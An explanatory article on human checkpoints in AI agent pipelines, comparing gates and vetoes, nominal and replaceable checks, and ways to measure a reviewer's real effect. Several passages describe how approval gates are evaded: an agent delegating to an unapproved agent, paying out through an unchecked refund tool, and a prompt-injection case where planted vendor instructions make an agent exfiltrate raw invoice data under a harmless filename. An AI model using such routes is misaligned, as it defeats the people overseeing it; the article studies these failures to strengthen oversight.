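# Human checkpoints in AI pipelines: when they constrain the system and when they are only nominal

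## What is a human checkpoint in an AI pipeline?

A human checkpoint is a step in an automated system where a person, the reviewer, approves, rejects, chooses or corrects what other parts of the system produce. The system is a pipeline, meaning that its components take one another's outputs as inputs. Besides the reviewer, these components include AI models and ordinary programs.

This arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop". The idea is that the machine will sometimes be wrong and a person can stop it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find it recommended in fields from healthcare to business software and in governance frameworks, but they also point out that an overseer's presence does not make the oversight reliable. In some pipelines the reviewer changes what the system does, while in others the outcomes would be the same if the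 reviewer were replaced by a rule that approves everything or by another piece of software.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a sense of how common these checkpoints are. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by AI agents built on its Claude models. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, and a tool call is one such action, like running code or sending an email.) A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls. Claude classified the calls one at a time, so the figure is an estimate. It counts people who were present but doesn't measure how often they changed anything.

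### A pipeline that pays invoices

Suppose a company pays a thousand supplier invoices a month. An AI model, the planner, reads the invoices, purchase orders and delivery notes and proposes payments, specifying the supplier, amount and bank account for each. A second model, the checker, compares each proposal with the company's rules and past payments and flags anything odd, such as an account number that changed last week. A reviewer in the finance department sees the proposal and any flags, then approves or rejects it. The executor, a program with access to the bank, sends the approved payments. In this example, 30 of the thousand proposals are wrong. Most are duplicates or mistaken amounts, and a few are frauds.

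Mitchell and colleagues describe the same division of labour among planners, executors and evaluators in current agent systems, and warn that interactions between these parts can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. In the invoice pipeline, for example, if the planner misreads a delivery note and passes on only a total, the reviewer sees a number that looks correct.

Many companies now also write software this way. The planner works out how to fix a bug, the executor edits the code, the checker runs the tests, and a programmer accepts or rejects the resulting "pull request", a proposed change that needs approval before it joins the main code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a report that one such system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week. She adds that this number doesn't show whether human review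 changed any verdict.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) represents systems like these as a graph with four kinds of node: agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints. At a checkpoint, execution pauses to obtain permission, clarification or other input from a person. In the paper's purchasing example, an agent negotiates with suppliers and handles routine reorders alone, but a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence behind them and the rule that triggered the review, and can approve, reject or modify the deal. The graph is useful because it treats the reviewer as one node among others, with inputs and outputs, which raises the question of what would happen if something else took the reviewer's place.

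### What the person can do there

The invoice review is a **gate**, a checkpoint that every output must pass before it takes effect. If the reviewer goes on holiday and nobody covers for her, no supplier gets paid.

With a **veto**, by contrast, actions go ahead unless the reviewer stops them. If the executor sends all payments at six o'clock by default, every payment goes out when she is on holiday, including the frauds. People often call this "human on the loop". The reviewer may have the same screen and powers in both arrangements, but they differ in what happens when she does nothing.

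Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, suggests that people change how they oversee a system as they get used to it. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same span, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that users shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though an interruption is weak evidence of a caught error, since 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

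Many checkpoints require more than a yes or no. The reviewer may have to choose which of two open orders an invoice belongs to, or correct an amount. When Claude Code stopped on its own, for example, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. When users interrupted it, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction.

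Checkpoints also differ in which items reach the person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes approval before execution, review after it, and escalation, in which the agent runs by itself until a risk signal brings in a person. With escalation, the finance reviewer would see only the payments that the checker flagged. This would save her a lot of work, but she could not catch a mistake that the checker missed.

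Finally, a person can audit payments after the money has gone. An audit has an effect only if somebody recovers the money or changes the rules for future payments, and how much that helps depends on whether the action is reversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but a transfer to a fraudster may well be irreversible.

A checkpoint shown on a diagram may also fail to stop the running system. Jarmak tested an approval queue she had built and found that scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for a person, because some components were missing. In such a case, clicking "approve" only records that somebody agreed.

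### Where the question comes from

People worried about the human in the loop long before AI agents existed. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three traditions, each of which gives the human a different job. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In weapons policy, the human authorises an action with grave consequences. In machine learning, people supply the labels and feedback that a model learns from.

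*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) summarises Bainbridge's classic 1983 argument about control rooms and cockpits, which is that automation leaves human operators with the tasks that suit them least: watching a system that usually works, and taking over when it fails in an unfamiliar way.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come from weapons policy. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that can attack only on a human command (in the loop), those that attack under the supervision of an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). These correspond to a gate, a veto and no checkpoint. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the second category to the US Defense Department's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". But Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon with a human on the loop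 as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. The idea that a checkpoint can be only nominal therefore dates from early in the use of these terms.

AI safety researchers had typically imagined very advanced AI as a single mind-like agent pursuing its goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed instead treating it as a collection of services, such as translation, design or planning, up to and including the service of developing new services. Complex services combine specialised ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler borrowed from software engineering the practice of separating what a service does from how it is implemented. You start with the behaviour you want and then ask what could provide it.

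Drexler wrote mainly about AI services. *AI Services as a Research Paradigm* (Kovařík, 2020) argues that even very advanced AI services would probably stay entangled with services "implemented on humans", and that human organisations are themselves clusters of services. It therefore proposes studying mixed systems, arguing that the effects of the AI parts are easier to understand when you look at the whole. The invoice pipeline is a small mixed system in which a person, for now, performs the service of stopping wrong payments.

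In the comments under Kovařík's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that most of the research questions the proposal raised were about how to design a good society in the face of new technology, and that economists or political theorists should take them on. Another commenter, Michael Dennis, replied that this was the main point, because people have long experience of institutions working and failing, and some of it might carry over to systems of AIs. On human checkpoints, at least, Dennis seems to have the stronger argument, though Shah is right that little of this is specific to AI. A second signature on a cheque, for example, is an old institutional device that fails in familiar ways.

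### Nominal checks and replaceable checks

A human check is a **nominal check** if replacing it with automatic approval would leave the outcomes practically unchanged. For example, if a manager signs all expense claims without opening them, the company would pay the same claims if they were approved automatically.

A **replaceable check** has a real effect, but an automated component could produce that effect as well or better. A ticket collector at a station entrance is an example. He constrains what happens, because some people would travel for free without him, but a turnstile that reads tickets would stop the same people.

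Somebody might conclude that "we don't need the person" in either case, but the consequences differ. Nothing gets worse if the manager stops signing, because her signature protected nothing, whereas the railway loses money if the collector goes home before anyone has installed a turnstile. Other checks are neither nominal nor replaceable. For example, the finance reviewer may know that the building site on an invoice closed in March, which isn't recorded in any database the checker can read.

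A check can be nominal without anyone being lazy. The reject button may not be connected to the executor. Reviewers may also have far too much to read, and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what they can handle. Or there may be nothing left to find, because the checker has already held back every bad payment. The distinction between constraining and nominal checks therefore differs from the one in *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, between ceremonial review (a formal sign-off) and substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence. *LAAF*'s distinction concerns what the reviewer does, and a reviewer can question the evidence without changing any outcome.

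When a gate is only nominal, the system has more autonomy than its owner's policy states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about pro forma approvals of an agent's work.

A **replacement test** can show whether a checkpoint is nominal. The company runs the same pipeline on the same invoices with something else in the reviewer's place, and compares what gets paid. It should do this as a simulation on last month's invoices, with the bank disconnected. The first replacement is a rule that approves everything. If the same payments go through, the check was nominal. If they don't, the company tries an automated reviewer and sees whether the results are as good as the person's. Where the person chooses between options or corrects drafts, the first replacement is instead a rule that always takes the first option or leaves the draft unchanged.

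The comparison has to cover good payments as well as bad ones, because a reviewer who rejected invoices at random would change the outcomes without being useful.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing by itself

Companies rarely run replacement tests. They usually have a log, and the easiest number to get from it is the share of items the reviewer approved. A very high share may suggest rubber-stamping but does not prove it.

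In the earlier example, 30 of the thousand invoices are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30, so the log shows a 97% approval rate. A reviewer who rejects 30 invoices at random has the same logged rate, but she will stop only about one wrong payment and hold up about 29 good ones.

Two other rates distinguish the perfect reviewer from the random one. The **catch rate** is the share of harmful or wrong items that the reviewer stops, and the **false-block rate** is the share of acceptable items that she stops. The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-block rate of zero, while the random reviewer has about 3% for both. Being stricter would not help the random reviewer, because if she rejected 300 invoices at random, both rates would rise to 30% and 21 of the 30 wrong payments would still go out. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly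 warns that a high correction rate in logs does not necessarily mean good oversight.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in which the agent asks permission for a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, while granting that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands are fine, users should approve 97% of them. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are able to say no. But people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, and perhaps far more plans than commands deserve rejection. Without knowing how many items in each group were bad, we can't tell from these two percentages where people were paying attention.

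The approval rate becomes informative once somebody has measured the error rate separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, states that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. In the invoice pipeline, a reviewer who approves all thousand payments has a catch rate of zero. If nobody knows the error rate, the company can add some deliberately wrong invoices, block them from reaching the bank, and count how many the reviewer stops.

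## Which positions in a pipeline let a person change the result?

Some checkpoints, like the one with the disconnected reject button, would be nominal no matter who the reviewer was. So it helps to ask what a reviewer's position lets her do before asking how good she is. Two recent papers give formal answers to the first question, and their answers differ for some ordinary checkpoints.

### The person as a source of answers

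*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, to describe pipelines that include a person. An oracle machine is a program that runs by itself until it reaches certain points, where it sends a question to an outside source (the "oracle") and continues with the answer. In a pipeline, the automated parts are the program and the person is the oracle. The developer can't predict the person's answers, which may be wrong or inconsistent, and has to write a program that can handle them.

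You can draw all the possible runs of such a program as a tree that forks wherever different answers send the program down different paths. Chiodo and colleagues use this tree to define a **real query**. For each possible answer a, let O(a) be the set of final outputs that the program could still produce after receiving it. The query is real if O(a) and O(b) differ for at least two answers a and b. It is not real if every answer leaves the same outputs possible, even if the answers lead down different paths. The first version of their paper required only that the tree fork at the query and that more than one output still be possible afterward, so a question that affected only the order of later steps could count as real.

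The person can also answer any question with an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output. Stopping does not count as an output when deciding whether a query is real.

Chiodo and colleagues then sort pipelines into three types, using the example of a route planner for a driver. In **trivial monitoring**, the program asks questions, but none is a real query. The planner shows one route, which the driver can accept or reject. In **endpoint action**, the program asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner shows several routes, with labels such as "fastest" and "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In **involved interaction**, the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, and the planner asks questions such as when she is travelling and what she needs to bring,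 with later questions depending on earlier answers. It may suggest taking the train, or travelling on a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

A fixed list of questions involves the driver less than it seems to, because answering twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to choosing once from a menu of 2^20 (about a million) routes. But this equivalence ignores an important human limit, since a driver who could answer twenty questions could never read a million routes.

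Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each real query gives the person more influence and another chance to see what the program is doing. They concede that many small exchanges may still barely change the output, and that heavy involvement makes it harder to assign responsibility for a failure.

Whether a query is real depends on the earlier queries as well as the question itself. In the paper's example, a program has to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. It first asks whether m is even. Either answer leaves every value of n possible, so this query isn't real. It then asks whether k is even. The answer settles whether n is even, so this query is real. If the program had skipped the first question, the second would not have been real either. The example also shows a weakness in the definition. The first answer matters, since reversing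 it would turn an even n into an odd one, but only in combination with the second. A person who gives such an answer has more influence than the definition implies.

### Necessary links and outside corrections

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by its causal role instead of by computation. A person's involvement is **constitutive** if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. It is **corrective** if the process produces outputs by default, but she can intervene to prevent, modify or override an output, or to change the process itself. They call constitutive involvement "human in the loop", which corresponds roughly to a gate, and corrective involvement "human on the loop", which corresponds roughly to a veto.

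A required sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become. Baum and Laux cite a well-known scale of automation on which a level 5 computer acts if the human approves, while a level 6 computer gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Level 6 is one step further towards autonomy on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind because the computer can act without the person's approval.

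Corrective involvement can happen at three times:

- **During** the process, as when the finance reviewer watches the payment queue and cancels a transfer before it goes out at six.
- **After** it, as when she reads last month's payments and tightens a rule.
- **In advance**, as when she decides that no new bank account may receive more than £5,000 until somebody has phoned the supplier.

A reviewer can intervene in an individual decision only if she can act before the output takes effect, regardless of how long the delay is. If payments wait in a queue until Friday and she can strike any of them out before then, her review counts as "during", while an audit a minute after the transfer counts as "after".

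Baum and Laux distinguish involvement in advance from ordinary system design by requiring that the person sets the limits for a particular deployment and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this idea for agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review. The person writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what happened and revises the document. They add that the document is only a statement of intent unless some mechanism makes the agent follow it. If that mechanism works, setting limits this way may constrain the pipeline more than approving every payment would, even if the person never sees a payment.

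In practice, people combine these positions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, found that they set constraints beforehand, followed the work as it happened and reviewed the results. They varied the amount of oversight depending on risk, trust and time pressure.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The finance reviewer in the invoice pipeline approves or rejects each payment. Under Baum and Laux's classification, her role is constitutive, the strongest causal role they define. But in Chiodo and colleagues' classification she is a trivial monitor, the weakest of three types, because she can only let the program finish or stop it, and they don't count stopping it as changing the result.

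Yet stopping may be the whole safety function, since the company wants to keep the 30 wrong payments from going out. Chiodo and colleagues call stopping "a crucial safety role", but they leave it out of their classification because they classify a pipeline by what it computes, and a program with only a stop button computes the same payment for every reviewer who lets it finish. For questions of safety, it seems better to treat "no payment" as one of the outputs, which makes her approval a real query.

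A reviewer who can only stop actions cannot prevent harm caused by an omission. If the planner overlooks an invoice, the reviewer has nothing to reject, and the supplier goes unpaid. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car is on a motorway.

Baum and Laux's definition has the opposite problem, since a gate satisfies it even if the person never reads anything. The manager who signs expense claims without opening them is constitutive, because no claim gets paid without her signature. Her check is still nominal under a replacement test, because an automatic approval in place of her signature would produce the same result. The definition doesn't detect this because it covers only what happens when nothing replaces her signature.

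Luo and Leon-Garcia ran three applications 50 times each on their prototype pipeline, which paused for human review an average of 1.3 to 9.3 times per run, depending on the application. A script approved everything so that the runs could finish unattended. They note that this tests the pausing and recording, not human judgement. It also shows that such a gate opens for any approval, whether it comes from a person or a script.

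Baum and Laux intend their two categories as descriptions of causal structure. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" without judging doesn't qualify, and Baum and Laux argue that a well-run veto may protect people better than a gate run by such a person.

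The table applies both accounts to the invoice pipeline, keeping Chiodo and colleagues' rule that stopping doesn't count.

| What the finance reviewer does | Type of query | Causal role | Can she change this payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves or rejects each payment | Trivial monitoring | Constitutive | Yes, by stopping it |
| Can cancel payments before six o'clock | Trivial monitoring | Corrective, during | Yes, by stopping it |
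| Picks one of several proposed payments | Endpoint action | Constitutive | Yes |
| Answers the planner's questions as it works | Involved interaction | Constitutive, if the planner waits for her | Yes |
| Audits last month's payments | None while the payment is processed | Corrective, after | No, only later ones |
| Sets payment limits | None while the payment is processed | Corrective, in advance | Only through the rule |

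Both accounts describe what a person in a given position could do. How often she actually does it is a matter for measurement.

### Powerless by design

A reviewer who formally holds one of the stronger positions in the table can still have no effect on the result because of how the rest of the pipeline works.

Harmful actions may take a path that has no checkpoint. Suppose every bank transfer needs the reviewer's approval, but the planner can also issue refunds through the company's online shop. A fraudster who persuades the planner to issue a refund gets the money without the reviewer's approval. *Metis* (2026), a paper on controlling software agents, warns that tools with equivalent effects can pass through different checks, so it has to be clear which paths a gate covers. Complete mediation, a long-standing principle in computer security, requires every access to go through the check.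 Luo and Leon-Garcia set the same condition for their own design.

An agent can also get around a gate by delegating. If it needs approval to send money, it may be able to hand the job to a second agent that doesn't. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that delegation can't bypass approval if every later agent in the chain of calls inherits the requirement. The proof covers only calls that pass through the governing algorithm, so it wouldn't apply to a refund tool that nobody had connected to that algorithm.

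A bypass also changes how Baum and Laux would classify the reviewer. She is a necessary link if the process is "bank transfers", but not if it is "money leaving the company", because money can leave without her. They make a similar point with a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes but chooses its own route and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is constitutive for the lane changes, corrective for the route, and too slow to correct the braking. When a company says it has a human in the loop, we should therefore ask which process that person is part of.

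A human checkpoint can miss cases when another component decides what reaches it. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, an agent that is unsure can request human review, but the orchestrator, which coordinates the other components, decides whether to pass the request on. The orchestrator may itself be a language model, and if it mistakes a fraud for a routine payment, the reviewer never sees the case. The design also allows checkpoints written into the application's specification, which are safer in this respect because they apply whatever the orchestrator concludes. Baum and colleagues likewise want the person to set the triggers for escalation beforehand, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or too much uncertainty. That helps, though a trigger based on the agent's own uncertainty will miss cases where the agent is confidently wrong.

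The reviewer may also get a choice in which all the options lead to the same result. Suppose the planner asks her whether to pay a fraudulent invoice today or on Friday. This is a real query if we describe the outputs by payment date, but not if we describe them by who gets the money, because the fraudster gets it either way. Whether a query is real therefore depends on how finely we describe the outputs, and for a safety check the description has to include the harm the check is meant to prevent.

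Adding "neither" to the menu would solve this problem. Chiodo and colleagues assume that the person can always stop the program, but real interfaces don't always allow it. They examined three published design patterns for human involvement in running systems and found that none covered abandoning a task instead of correcting it. Correcting a task demands more of the reviewer, who may be able to see that an invoice is wrong without knowing the right amount. Chiodo and colleagues also mention a cruder version of the failure, in which the reviewer is asked a sensible question but the answer has no effect, or the opposite of the intended one.

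Finally, a person's decision can come too late to change the result. Chiodo and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her. It first warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about human reaction time, and the operator took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The operator had been looking down for the last six seconds, and somebody watching the road might have braked in time, but nobody could have used a warning that late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in software agents, where asking a person after taking an irreversible action is "notification rather than control".

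Asking for approval too early can fail as well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a consent screen shown only before the work starts gives nobody a way to intervene in the work or interrupt it. An approval can also go stale. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an application approves marking an invoice as paid, and the company then blocklists the supplier. The software may still act on the outdated approval.

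Zhang and colleagues built a program that ties each approval to the current state of the data and to a single use. Where the database allows it, the program holds changes back until it has compared them with what was approved. It rejected every mismatch across 39 combinations of business tasks and deliberately introduced faults, each run three times. If a payment has already gone to the bank, however, the program can only halt the steps that follow.

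### Work split into harmless pieces

A reviewer who sees every action in time to reject it can also miss a harm that no single action contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice pipeline. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

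The reviewer's answer can change the result here, if we count stopping as an output. But she can respond only to what the program shows her, so if a clean report and a contaminated one produce the same prompt, she has no basis for treating them differently. If she is stricter, she also blocks clean reports.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters by having 80 volunteers each judge six harmless and six unsafe requests. Those who saw a conventional description of the next step approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log of events. A fourth group saw the same facts as the log group, plus a statement of the combined effect of the steps, and approved 24.2%.

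It is fairly clear that showing reviewers more information helped, but not that assembling it for them helped further. After adjustment, the group with the summary approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the log group, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. A third of the unsafe requests were also wrong in ways visible in the request itself, so the study didn't only test violations split across several pieces of work. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each of the two groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. The sample is small, but this suggests that one summary sentence may not be enough when there are many pieces.

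In other cases no step completes anything forbidden, but the overall pattern is wrong. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's calendar. Each refusal is easy to justify because the slot is taken or the request came late. Over a week, though, most of the declined meetings are with students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but she could approve each refusal without noticing it.

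Showing her only the overall plan creates the reverse problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that somebody who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in one of the actions that follow. If the company divides the work among several reviewers, each may see only a part that looks harmless on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points instead. Where agents delegate to other agents, it makes whoever runs the coordinating layer responsible for keeping oversight coherent across the whole chain. In the invoice pipeline, that would mean making somebody responsible for all the money that leaves the company, whichever tool sends it.

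## How can a person's effect on outcomes be measured?

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's effect is a replacement test. Researchers have also proposed formulas that estimate the reviewer's influence from records of the reviewer's and the machine's decisions. The two approaches can give very different results, mainly because a reviewer can have a lot of influence and still make outcomes worse.

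### The replacement test

The test holds the rest of the pipeline fixed, feeds it the same items, and fills the checkpoint in four ways:

- with the reviewer,
- with automatic approval,
- with a random reviewer, who rejects as many items as the real one but picks them by lot,
- with an automated reviewer, such as a classifier (a model that sorts actions into harmful and acceptable).

Each run produces a loss, which is the cost of the harmful items that got through plus the cost of blocking acceptable ones. The value of the check is then:

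value = loss under automatic approval − loss with the reviewer − cost of reviewing

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Each harmful action that goes through costs £1,000, and each acceptable action that is blocked costs £10 in delay. The reviewer catches 14% of the harmful actions and blocks 3% of the acceptable ones, while the classifier catches 89% and blocks 1%.

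| What fills the checkpoint | Harmful actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 100 | 0 | £100,000 |
| Random reviewer | about 97 | about 308 | about £99,969 |
| Reviewer | 86 | 297 | £88,970 |
| Classifier | 11 | 99 | £11,990 |

The reviewer saves £11,030, or about £1.10 per action. If a review costs more than that, the company would do better to approve everything. At a wage of £30 an hour, £1.10 pays for a little over two minutes of review.

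Her check isn't nominal. The random reviewer's result shows that nearly all of the saving comes from her judgement about which actions to reject. But the classifier could replace her check, because it saves £88,010.

These results depend on the costs and on how common harm is, as well as on the reviewer. If blocking an acceptable action cost £50 instead of £10, her false blocks would cost £14,850, more than the £14,000 of harm she prevents. If 10 in 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 100, she would prevent £1,400 of harm and cause about £3,000 of delay, so the company would lose money even before paying her.

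The reviewer's effect also depends on the rest of the pipeline. If she works behind the classifier, only 11 harmful actions reach her. At her usual catch rate she stops one or two of them, which saves about £1,540, but her false blocks cost about £2,940. Her review is then a net loss, although it was worth having without the classifier.

That calculation assumes she catches 14% of whatever the classifier misses, but the true share may be higher or lower. If she knows something the classifier doesn't, for example that a building site closed in March, she may catch most of the 11. If she relies on the same clues as the classifier, she may catch none. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that the value of a second source of information depends on how much it adds to the first. The paper is about what an AI adds to a person, but the same reasoning applies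 to what a person adds to an AI.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table assumes we know which actions were harmful. In a real pipeline we don't know this for every action, because when the reviewer blocks one, nobody finds out what it would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

In a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release somebody on a signature alone or require cash bail. Once the judge requires cash, nobody can observe whether the person would have reoffended after release on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this problem by using a trial that randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation.

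Randomisation makes the two groups of cases alike, so both contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. Suppose that judges release 700 of these harmless people on a signature in one group of 1,000 cases, and 720 in another group of the same size. We don't know how many harmless people had to post cash in either group, but there must be about 20 fewer in the second. Researchers can observe the difference in harmful releases and add it to this difference to work out which group of decisions had fewer errors, without knowing the total in either.

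The method is weaker for a decision-maker the trial never used, such as the algorithm acting alone. When the judge required cash from somebody the algorithm would have released, the outcome of release is unknown, so the data give only an upper and a lower bound on the algorithm's performance compared with the judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues also vary the relative weight of the two kinds of error and work out which weights lead the evidence to favour each system. A company could do the same if its managers disagree about how bad a delayed payment is.

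*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving people enough time and resources to establish the right answers for a sample of past cases from an AI pipeline. The company can then compare these answers with what its reviewers catch under a normal workload.

### Replaying the log or running the pipeline again

The easiest replacement test reuses saved runs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) explains when this is valid. If the agent finishes its work before the reviewer sees it, swapping the reviewer doesn't change the work, and the company can replay the log with a different decision-maker. If the reviewer's decision affects what the agent does next, the company has to run or simulate the pipeline again with each replacement. For example, an invoice planner might respond to a rejection by splitting the payment into two smaller ones, and a log from a month of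 automatic approvals would not contain that response.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the replay method on 16 agent systems that answered questions about patients' medical records. The agents stated how confident they were, and answers below a confidence threshold went to human review. Two of the agents were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases when working alone. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of the first agent's answers but only 29.6% of the second's. The amount of human review an agent needs therefore depends not only on its accuracy but also on how reliably it states lower confidence when it is wrong.

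This kind of calculation requires a figure for how often human review produces the right answer, and companies often have to assume one. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest figure at which the system would still meet its target. For example, if an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right, it contributes 56 correct answers per 100 cases. If the target is 76, reviewers must get at least 20 of the remaining 30 right, or about 67%. The actual method sets the figure slightly higher to allow for sampling error. The company can then test whether its reviewers reach that figure.

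A reviewer's performance can also change with the number of cases she gets. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as cases accumulate, and finds that sending them more cases can make the outcome less safe. This is a simulation on scored agent actions, not a study of people, but it means we shouldn't use a catch rate measured at 50 cases a day in the value formula for 500.

A silent swap also misses any effect the reviewer has just by being there. A supplier who knows a person reads every invoice may not attempt fraud. If the company quietly switches to automatic approval for a month, the supplier still believes somebody is reading, and the test will show little harm. Fraud may increase only once suppliers learn of the change. A replay of last month's invoices has the same problem, since suppliers submitted them all while the reviewer was in place.

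Ben-Michael and colleagues state the corresponding assumption for bail, which is that the recommendation can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision. The assumption fails if the judge tells the defendant about the recommendation. For a human checkpoint, it excludes deterrence by definition. To include deterrence, the company would have to announce the swap and see how everybody responds, which it should probably do only where mistakes do little harm.

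### How much of the result comes from the person?

Many companies log what the machine recommended and what the person did, but have no reliable record of who was right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that works without such a record. They call it "causal responsibility", meaning the person's unique share in determining what the system does, not the person's blame for it.

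The measure uses **entropy**, which describes how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. An event that happens 20% of the time has about 0.72 bits, because you would usually be right to guess that it won't happen. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about Z once you know Y.

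Douer and Meyer define the person's share as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system finally takes, and the automation variables are everything the machine measured, concluded and recommended. The person's share is 0 if these variables predict the action perfectly and 1 if they provide no information about it.

Suppose a machine flags 20% of items as faulty, and a reviewer follows its verdict 98% of the time, whether or not it flagged the item. Once we know the verdict, there is a 2% chance that she departs from it, which corresponds to 0.141 bits of uncertainty about her decision. She rejects 98% of the flagged items and 2% of the others, or 21.2% of all items, so if we don't know the verdict, the uncertainty is 0.745 bits. Dividing 0.141 by 0.745 gives about 0.19, the fraction of the uncertainty that remains once we know the verdict.

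A person who overrides the machine 2% of the time thus has a 19% share. The share is larger than the override rate because entropy measures unpredictability, and most of the system's actions were already fairly predictable.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified model of an autonomous weapon. The machine classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and a person decides whether to attack. The main input is each one's sensitivity, or how well they can tell targets from non-targets. (Technically, it is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of object, measured in standard deviations.)

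The person's share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the person, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, the share was 40–60% if both were good and 60–80% if both were poor, because a poor machine's advice is of little use even to a poor observer.

The person's share also rises if she and the machine's designers value the outcomes differently. In one case where the machine was three times as sensitive as the person, her share was below 10% when their decision thresholds were similar, but 40–50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. For example, someone who dreads hitting a civilian has good reason to second-guess a machine designed to miss no targets, however accurate its sensors are.

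In this model, a gate and a veto can give the person exactly the same share, because she has the same information and makes the same choice between attacking and holding fire in both, and the formula measures only how that choice depends on the machine. But the model does not include time and assumes that the person always decides, so it leaves out the cases in which she does nothing, where a gate and a veto differ.

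The other assumptions also favour the person. They assume that she is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines its verdict optimally with her own observation. They also assume that her observation is independent of the machine's, as it might be if one used a camera and the other radar. A finance reviewer who sees only what the planner shows her has much less to add. The calculation also requires stable behaviour, so it becomes unreliable while the person is learning, tiring or coming to trust the machine.

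### Trying the formula on real people

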